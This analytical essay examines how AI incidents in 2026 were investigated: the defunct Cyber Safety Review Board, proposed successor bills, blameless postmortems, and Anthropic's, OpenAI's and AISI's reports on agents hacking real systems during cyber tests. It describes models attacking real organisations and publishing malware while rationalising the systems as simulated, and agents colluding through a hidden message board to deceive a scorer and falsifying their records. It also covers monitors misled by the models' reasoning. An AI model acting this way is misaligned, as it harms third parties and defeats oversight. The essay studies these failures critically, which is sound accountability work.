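DHS dismissed the members as President Trump's second term began, saying that it wanted to cut costs. The savings must have been small, since the members were unpaid and the board had no full-time staff. Hanson reported that four Democratic senators wrote that the Salt Typhoon review had "effectively terminated" on January 20, 2025. Trump did not need a new executive order to stop the board's work. He left Biden's order in force, but the board had no members. He would need Congress to abolish the National Transportation Safety Board, although he can now dismiss its members too.

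No other body has taken over the board's work. In November 2026 Microsoft's email service failed for most of a day, the FAA stopped departures nationwide, a bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking and a classified network at the National Security Agency went down. Microsoft wrote its own postmortem. The FAA is investigating its failure jointly with L3Harris, the contractor that had been installing a router at one of the suspected sites. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) calls such explanations "self-serving", though perhaps accurate. The old board might not have helped, because it had never reviewed an accidental outage and depended on officials to assign it one.

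### Two bills for a successor

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president and the Senate would appoint its five members on the same terms as members of the transportation board. The new board could subpoena witnesses, examine near misses and look for gaps in regulation, but it would not assign legal fault (Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). It would mainly investigate hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whether an intrusion into a private platform such as Hugging Face would qualify.

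Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, followed with a House bill on November 17. They also propose safeguards for the government's own AI agents, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Their board has a better political start than Markey's, but they would put it inside CISA, where the last one lost companies' trust. Greene has suggested the Office of the National Cyber Director as a possible home, but that office is in the White House, so the board would still not be independent of the president.

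Neither bill would give a software board an equivalent of the FAA to send its reports to. Herr told senators that aviation investigators have one obvious regulator to persuade, while a software board has to persuade many companies and agencies. He suggested that Congress name two or three agencies that would have to consider the board's reports and explain what they did in response. Both bills were still in committee in November, and if they do not pass by January 3, 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

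## Blameless postmortems and Anthropic's two accounts of the Claude incidents

Most software failures never reach an outside board. The company responsible writes a postmortem that often only its staff read. When a company publishes one, its first explanation can be wrong, as Microsoft's was about its stolen key. In 2026 Anthropic took six weeks to withdraw its first explanation of why its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

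### How a blameless postmortem works

At Google, the people involved in a significant outage have to write the postmortem themselves. According to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017), the document covers the impact, a timeline, the causes, what worked and what didn't, and action items. The timeline runs from the events that led to the outage through the engineers' attempts to diagnose it. The impact section quantifies the damage, such as lost queries or revenue. Action items should preferably go into the bug tracker, each with a named owner.

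Teams agree beforehand on what triggers a postmortem, because an engineer who has just caused an outage is poorly placed to decide whether it deserves one. Typical triggers are downtime that users notice, any loss of data, or a failure that monitoring missed. Senior engineers then review the draft to check that it analyzes the causes deeply enough and gives the fixes the right priority.

Etsy, an online marketplace, helped to popularise blameless postmortems. John Allspaw, who ran its technical operations, explained in 2012 that engineers there could describe what they had done, seen and assumed without fear of punishment. The purpose is to get more useful reports. Suppose an engineer deletes a live database, thinking it is a test copy. An engineer who expects to be fired will write only that there was "a configuration error". One who feels safe can add that the two databases had almost the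 same name and that colleagues had nearly made the same mistake before, so the company learns that it should rename them.

Blameless postmortems have weaknesses. Their readers are usually colleagues, who share the writer's assumptions and sometimes the responsibility for what went wrong. The writers know what happened during an outage but may not know why managers cut the testing budget a year earlier, and few people would volunteer to investigate their own bosses.

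Action items also get lost. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024), a preliminary study of incident reports, identified 50 lessons, only 29 of which had a recorded action, though companies may have recorded others elsewhere. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) cites earlier research in which staff often didn't rank action items because they considered all of them necessary. Which ones they completed then depended on available engineering time.

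Good evidence that postmortems reduce repeat failures is hard to find. Companies that publish their postmortem policies rarely show whether the practice leads to lasting learning, according to *Learning From Software Failures* (2025). A fair test would compare how often similar failures recur in teams that do and don't finish their action items, but the companies hold that data.

### One week in July

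OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. It halted all such tests that same day after seeing signs that Claude had reached the internet. By July 24 it had found three incidents. It contacted the affected organisations on July 27, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. It published a report on July 30.

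The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to the contractor Irregular, was misconfigured and did have access. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, Claude broke into real systems.

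Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. An alignment failure would mean the model was inclined to act in ways its developer did not intend. On this account, Claude attacked real systems because it believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were part of a simulation.

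Anthropic also invoked "a blameless postmortem culture" and promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That was a decent way to treat a contractor, but Google and Etsy use "blameless" to mean protecting individuals so that they will explain how a mistake happened. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular but did not explain what each side had thought or whose job it was to check, which a good blameless postmortem would have covered.

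Reviewers in blameless postmortems ask why an action seemed sensible to the person who took it, and they generally accept the answer in good faith. In July, Anthropic treated Claude in much the same way. This was a problem because Claude is Anthropic's product, so interpreting its actions charitably was also charitable to the company.

### The fourth incident

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation of the incidents, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

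Anthropic's explanation changed in stages. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, the company blamed both its operational security and two faults in the models, but left several questions open. Its full findings followed on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first fault was biased reasoning, or reading evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing. The second was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

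The four models had behaved quite differently:

| Model | What it did | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Kept going after recognising that the system was real | Assumed it had permission and almost never questioned this |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed | Convinced itself that it was in a simulation | Explained away strong evidence that the internet was real |
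| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Stopped once it realised that the target was real | May have stopped by luck |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's system | Not yet found | Tried eight times to quit the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it |

### Testing what Claude believed

Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5. Throughout the run, the model's chain of thought described the internet as simulated, and in July the company largely took this at face value. In September, it reported two main tests of whether the belief was well founded and whether the belief explained the model's actions.

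In one test, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result it had received during the run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. In the other actions, its reasoning treated the evidence as part of the simulation (72%) or did not address whether it was real (27%).

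The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The original prompt included a statement that Mythos 5 had no internet access, which the copies did not see. Anyone who has just heard that an exercise is simulated will tend to assume that a realistic website is part of the simulation. The copies also had to answer a direct question about realism, while Mythos 5 could ignore the issue as it worked.

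The other test is more convincing. Researchers restarted the model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence to make the internet look more real or more fake, and compared what it did next. If an honest mistake had caused the attack, a model that realised the internet might be real should have held back.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it acknowledged that the system might be real in about 11% of reruns, and stronger evidence raised that share to 88%. But it went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns either way. It abandoned the original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

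Anthropic also tried reminding the model which systems were within the exercise. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder came just before its next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The company suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent actions outweigh an instruction. Mythos 5 may have held a false belief, but weakening that belief did not change what it did, so the July explanation of this incident was at best incomplete.

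In reruns, Opus 4.7's behaviour depended instead on whether it had permission. The model had already recognised that its target was real, and more evidence of this made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

The result for the internal research model was the most awkward for Anthropic. In July the company had cited this model's decision to stop as one reason for "cautious optimism" and a hint that more advanced models might behave better. When researchers reran the model from the point of that decision, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

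Anthropic describes the limits of reruns. Another model has to invent the replies from websites and other tools. The earlier part of the transcript stays in place, so a model that has already misbehaved may continue to do so. Other AI models graded most of the results, and staff could not check them all. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage, because a badly calibrated grader would distort the results in both conditions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post on investigating a model's motives, points out that investigators need at least the full transcript and copies of the files for a rerun, and that even these may not be enough if the model was using live outside services.

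### A model's reasoning as testimony

Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". A chain of thought is closer to a witness statement than to a flight recorder's data. It may be sincere and correct, sincere but mistaken, or a justification for something the model was going to do anyway.

Researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to its plan, the model said they might in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it carried the plan out, it hardly ever did. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it conceded some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it backed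 away from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

These answers contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports of a belief. But the answers also changed with the wording of the questions, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone. Tools for reading a model's internal activity found weak signs of doubts that never appeared in its written reasoning. Those tools sometimes produce false statements, and Anthropic did not treat their results as decisive.

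Investigators can come close to returning a model to the moment of decision with one fact changed, which they can't do with a human witness. That is a good reason not to settle for the model's first account.

Mythos 5's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it read the full transcript, but about half with the reasoning removed. Reviewers still need the reasoning, since the monitor caught the research model's attack only because that model had stated the harm in its reasoning. They would do better to read the actions alone first, then the reasoning, and look closely wherever the two don't match.

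This weakness may also affect the search of 481 million transcripts, since Claude reviewed the ones that the first pass flagged. If the reviewing model could see the reasoning, it may have accepted other false accounts. The search did find all four known incidents again, including the Mythos 5 one, which is somewhat reassuring.

### A correction, or the milder cause first?

On a charitable reading, Anthropic reviewed itself, got something wrong and corrected it. Starting with an innocent explanation was defensible. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour by a model had a benign explanation. In one, models disabled a shutdown mechanism, apparently because they were confused about which of two instructions took priority, and they stopped once researchers clarified this.

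The July report also contained much of the evidence against its conclusion. Anthropic quoted Mythos 5's early reasoning that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and disclosed that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising that a system was real. Anthropic said the account reflected its current understanding and promised to update it.

In September Anthropic went further and publicly criticised one of its own product decisions, which a company that cared only about its reputation would not have done. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included exercises meant to teach the model appropriate boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic chose it even though it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The company is now "reasonably confident" that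 leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

The less charitable reading is that the first explanation was convenient for Anthropic. An operational failure is fairly easy to fix, a contractor was partly responsible for this one, and it reflected less badly on the models that Anthropic sells. The explanation also set Anthropic apart from OpenAI. The July report ended with four differences between the two companies' incidents, and two of them, the operational cause and the research model's decision to stop, looked much weaker by September. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that developers face financial, competitive and political pressure to offer a coherent story early. Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing files for outsiders, so nobody can say whether it would have looked again if no outsiders had been involved.

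The mistake in the July account seems more likely to have been honest than calculated, because Anthropic published so much of the material that undermined the account. But organizations tend to make this kind of mistake when they review themselves, and the account misled anyone who relied on it, whatever the company's motives.

The first explanation was partly right. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. When researchers gave the internal research model a way to quit without penalty, it gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its original target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit but could not. Anthropic's mistake in July was to treat a bad test environment and bad model behavior as competing explanations, when both were present.

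The September assessment also deserves some caution because it includes good news about the company's newer products. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

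Outsiders have already questioned a similar claim. In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report from AISI. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two reports differed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested. Readers of the July report had no second account to compare it with.

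### Decisions and promises

Anthropic's reports are much more detailed about Claude than about the people in charge of it. In April the company began a large effort to strengthen its security and moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work. According to its August post, the effort missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. The post does not explain why, or whether anyone had raised the risk. The September assessment gives the reasons for choosing the more usable Mythos 5, but not who made the choice or whether anybody objected. A blameless review should be able to describe senior managers' decisions, even if it doesn't name junior engineers.

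METR wants companies to log incidents like these and investigate the worst ones, including how a model's motives arose from its training and use. The Decoder reports that METR would prefer independent researchers to run these investigations, or at least review them in depth. Independent researchers would be freer than employees to ask about managers' role in the incidents.

The record on action items is better. By August 31 Anthropic had built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and ends the run. It had also asked outside testers to adopt new practices:

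- They should verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.
- They should confirm that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.
- Prompts should give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

In September Anthropic promised regular reports on what it learns about its models' behaviour. The next month it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), about cases it considered significantly less severe. Anthropic again rated the severity itself, and it withheld some details to protect the organisations involved. The reports give few deadlines and no named owners for the remaining work, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had dropped any of it.

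### What speed cost

Anthropic's speed did some good. It stopped the tests on the first day of its search and contacted the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents. Two of those organisations might never have known about the incidents if Anthropic hadn't told them.

But the quick search missed the fourth incident, so the organisation affected in January did not hear about it until August at the earliest. The quick explanation also spread, and the correction did not fully replace it. On July 31, bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) stated as fact that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article about the September assessment, described the two faults in the models but still said that the environment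 had lied by accident "and the model believed it".

Anthropic has attributed its overconfidence in July to its wish to disclose the incidents promptly. The affected organisations needed to know quickly what Claude had accessed and when, but nobody needed an explanation of the cause within a week. Like the NTSB, Anthropic could have published the facts first and the cause later, saying in July that it did not yet know why the models had behaved as they did.

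Factual errors are also easier to correct. The September assessment needed two corrections the day after it came out. The malicious software had been available for less than an hour, not 90 minutes, and the research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several. Both corrections made the incidents look slightly milder, and neither affected the explanation.

The Next Web praised the assessment as unusually specific for a corporate disclosure, but pointed out that the search must have been expensive. Few other developers could examine 481 million transcripts, and even Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January. Legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it, so a developer that never searches its transcripts may have nothing to report.

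## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: what outside investigators were allowed to see

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to send each other messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They got past OpenAI's controls, and some falsified parts of their records. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was affected, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20.

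On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the whole incident, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report on how the agents had behaved.

### What OpenAI reported about itself

OpenAI disclosed that its staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
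- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, fixed several weaknesses and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

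OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It also conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The word "hindsight" doesn't fit June 27 well, because the responders already had the main facts that day and somebody judged that the run could continue. That judgement may have been reasonable given what they knew, but readers would need to know the reasons. OpenAI said its report concentrated on technical lessons and left its handling of such incidents to a separate review that was still under way.

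OpenAI's wording is also somewhat self-exonerating. In the heading above the description of its test set-up, OpenAI states that such evaluations "were conducted in a secure environment", even though the report is about agents repeatedly getting out of that environment.

Forlini noticed that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents, and that its report had none of the code and system evidence in Hugging Face's own postmortem. OpenAI was more forthcoming in a blog post the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which quoted the agents' messages and reasoning and called the incident a "warning shot".

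The two reports also describe the agents' motives differently. OpenAI called the agents' actions a byproduct of trying to solve their tasks, and named looking up solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. The accounts are compatible, since OpenAI's blog post mentions that many agents carried on after they had an answer. But readers of OpenAI's report alone could have missed that hundreds of agents worked together to deceive an examiner, which is much more alarming than the familiar cheating of looking up answers.

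### The terms

METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, and their people started work that evening.

| Term | What it was |
|---|---|
| People | Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, working under contract to METR |
| Time on site | Six days in three visits, the last on August 15 and 16. The original plan was two days. |
| Questions | Seven |
| Dates | June 26 to July 13, set by OpenAI |
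| Payment | None, but free computing credits, of which they used about $400,000 |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board |
| Staff | Conversations of some depth with nine researchers |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that played a small part in the attack. They could not use the main model involved. |
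| Publication | OpenAI could remove anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work |

The seven questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test contributed. None of them covered why OpenAI's staff had acted as they did.

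The first six questions resembled ones that METR had published the day before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It was a fair question, because the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken in the way the instructions require, and an agent with an impossible task has more reason to cheat. But it is also the question most likely to put some of the blame on the designers, who are outside OpenAI. OpenAI chose to run the test, and had some warning from its own results that tasks might be impossible. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board.

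The investigators could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it left Wijk and colleagues with only the model's transcripts and ruled out the best check on its reasoning, which is to rerun the model with one fact changed. When researchers did this for the Claude incidents, Anthropic's first explanation did not hold up.

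### What they could not ask

The agreement put every other question out of scope. Besides the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation and remedies, it excluded:

- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13
- other organisations the agents might have attacked, unless the attack was a step towards Hugging Face
- whether this was part of a pattern of similar incidents
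- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security damage went

They also had no mandate to confirm anything in OpenAI's report, which they did not see before it came out.

OpenAI said it chose June 26 as the start date because a model first gained administrator access that day to the system that agents used for their messages, and July 13 as the end date because that was the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. The dates make sense for a study of the attack, but a study of how OpenAI failed to prevent it would have to start in May, when staff first saw the message board.

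The exclusions largely overlap with the subjects of OpenAI's deferred review. On August 26 the public got two detailed accounts of what the agents did, but no outsider had examined the decision to let the June run continue or the decision to restart the tests in July.

### Testing whether the evidence was complete

OpenAI first gave the investigators a partial copy of the message board and about 80 transcripts it had selected. They asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts, then the full message board late on the last day of the visit. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. On August 3, they proposed a broader set of records that would show whether they had seen everything relevant, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without the records, saying they would take substantial time to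 assemble.

On their second visit, the investigators measured the gaps in the transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could find the writer of only three. OpenAI found six with a more detailed search, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and put the share of writers found at roughly 30%. So the investigators had been working with less than half of the relevant activity. There is no sign that OpenAI hid the rest. It had picked transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would miss agents that helped in less obvious ways.

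OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The transcripts were chosen by a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a probable author.

The fuller records changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their transcripts. They also discovered that a term they had taken for a project stage was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, their published report would have included neither fact.

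Other reviewers could use the same test whenever they have two separate records of the same events. It is much better than asking the organisation whether it has handed over everything, but it can't detect material missing from both records, and OpenAI had supplied both. The investigators also had to accept OpenAI's statement that nobody had redacted the transcripts, although they saw no evidence of redaction.

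### An OpenAI model reads the transcripts

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked what they could but admitted that they had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent".

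They gave three reasons to worry about this, starting with ordinary error. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

The model was also too lenient in its assessment of the agents it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-sounding description, the analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to look again, suggested that the first had if anything overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the action. Anthropic had a similar problem when one of its monitors accepted Mythos 5's account of its own actions.

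Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol might have lied. The same model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be out of bounds, and reading about that might have encouraged it to cover for those agents. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

Some findings depend on this model more than others. Anyone with access to the message board could count its messages, but the figure of 700 attackers comes from the model's classification of transcripts. So does the analysis of motives, which suggested that about 60% of a sample of 100 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check that analysis carefully, and they hardly read the results of several other searches.

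The reassuring findings are the least reliable, because a charitable reader tends to overlook misconduct. Wijk and colleagues reported that agents rarely seemed to be trying to avoid detection by humans, but warned that stronger examples could exist. An earlier search for deception had completely missed the falsified transcripts.

The investigators doubt they could have covered this much material in the time without AI, and they are surely right. But in principle they did not have to use a model from OpenAI, of a type involved in the incident. A model from another developer would have had different blind spots. If OpenAI did not want to send its records to a rival, it could have run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. Investigators could also test the model by mixing in a few transcripts that they already know contain misconduct and counting how many it reports.

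### Who could change the report

OpenAI gave feedback on successive drafts between August 2 and August 24. Besides the redactions, the investigators made corrections and changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used.

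When OpenAI cut something, it and the investigators tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about the cut. Where they could not agree, the investigators' assurance that nothing important was missing covers the cut. So a company can keep its secrets, but it can't silently remove key evidence unless the investigators go along with it. The investigators still have to judge what counts as important.

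That judgement is harder to trust because concern about future access influenced the investigators' drafting, as they admitted. They explained that METR's work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". Readers can't tell which passages would have been blunter without that concern. The report is still uncomfortable for OpenAI in places. For example, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent even considering alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

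METR works under similar constraints elsewhere. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before the incident, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before it was published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The August terms improved on the June ones because OpenAI could remove information but had no general right to approve the text.

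METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and computing credits, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR lists its past assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. The three it labels "no company involvement" are all of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. So METR can test a downloadable model without the developer's permission, but it cannot investigate an incident that way, because the developer holds the transcripts.

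### Whether this was independent

Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, thinks AI companies ignore how other industries handle outside scrutiny. In a newspaper article excerpted by the institute, she said that makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders still get access. Her comparison answers OpenAI's argument about intellectual property well. But aviation investigators have legal authority, and the NTSB still struggled to get full answers from the FAA. The three outside investigators in this case, who were there by invitation for six days, were unlikely to do better.

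The limits on scope are a more serious problem than the redactions, because readers can see where OpenAI cut something, but nobody knows what investigators would have found in the excluded weeks. After the incident, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. In September, after the agents' posts on the German website had come to light, Fortune (2026) reported that Ryan said OpenAI had refused to answer. METR's published questions included whether an incident was part of a pattern, but OpenAI's terms left that question out.

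OpenAI could have given the incident investigators wider access, because it was giving such access to other outsiders at the same time. From July 21 to August 11, one METR employee and one Redwood employee tested whether agents could evade OpenAI's internal monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their access to the company's source code, internal documents and monitor settings, and their interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers. The testers found new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report. The incident investigators, however, could not look up data in OpenAI's systems and had to request it. A company gains more from outsiders who find weaknesses it can fix than from outsiders who establish what its staff overlooked, so it is likely to give the latter less access.

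METR defends accepting these terms by saying that it got in early, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and that the company's staff were helpful during a very busy period. Its researchers said the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". This argument has some merit. OpenAI had no obligation to invite them back but did so twice, and each invitation improved the report and made the incident look more complicated. An investigator who arrived with a subpoena months later might have found fewer records and staff less willing to talk.

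Work done by invitation can also have consequences. In November METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up development of new models. The findings led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

But "precedent" is too strong a word. If OpenAI had not extended the first visit, the investigators would have had a small, unrepresentative set of transcripts and no way to demand the rest. The August report is good evidence that access by invitation can produce useful findings about a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it can hold the company to account, because the company excluded its own conduct from the investigation.

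### From two days to several months

Outsiders have since gained more time and better terms. In September Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before anyone makes those problems public, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, but it mostly helps the company when the findings are about its own conduct.

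OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced the longest stay, with six people on site for four months.

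Apollo's terms for publication are clearer than the ones METR had in August. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions, and may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work.

The rules on talking to staff are much tighter. OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. These rules protect OpenAI from rumour, but they would also discourage an employee from telling an outsider about a warning that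 managers had ignored. Some staff may already be nervous. In October, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings showed the risks of letting AI companies oversee themselves.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would probably be the best record of who knew about the agents' message board in May and June. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

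In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but wrote that it does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. Both points are fair. The assessments OpenAI has announced are also limited to its models, tests and monitors, so outsiders who want to know what its staff knew and decided would have to negotiate access again after the next incident.

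## The UK AI Security Institute reports on its own failed test

AISI tests AI models by running them as agents on its own machines, though it does not build them. It was therefore an operator as well as an overseer when its agents targeted real people in July 2026.

The exercise compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise hacking. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. On July 28, AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI then searched all the transcripts and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI published its report on August 4.

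AISI wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of runs went as intended. This is true of the 122 runs taken together, but only 43 of them used Mythos 5, and it misbehaved in nine of those, or about one in five. AISI published these counts but did not state the rate.

### What AISI conceded

Besides admitting that it had been slow to reconsider open internet access, AISI made some specific and embarrassing concessions:

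- AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It did not anticipate that they would use it against real people.
- It had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. The alarm came from general security monitoring.
- In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the right instructions.
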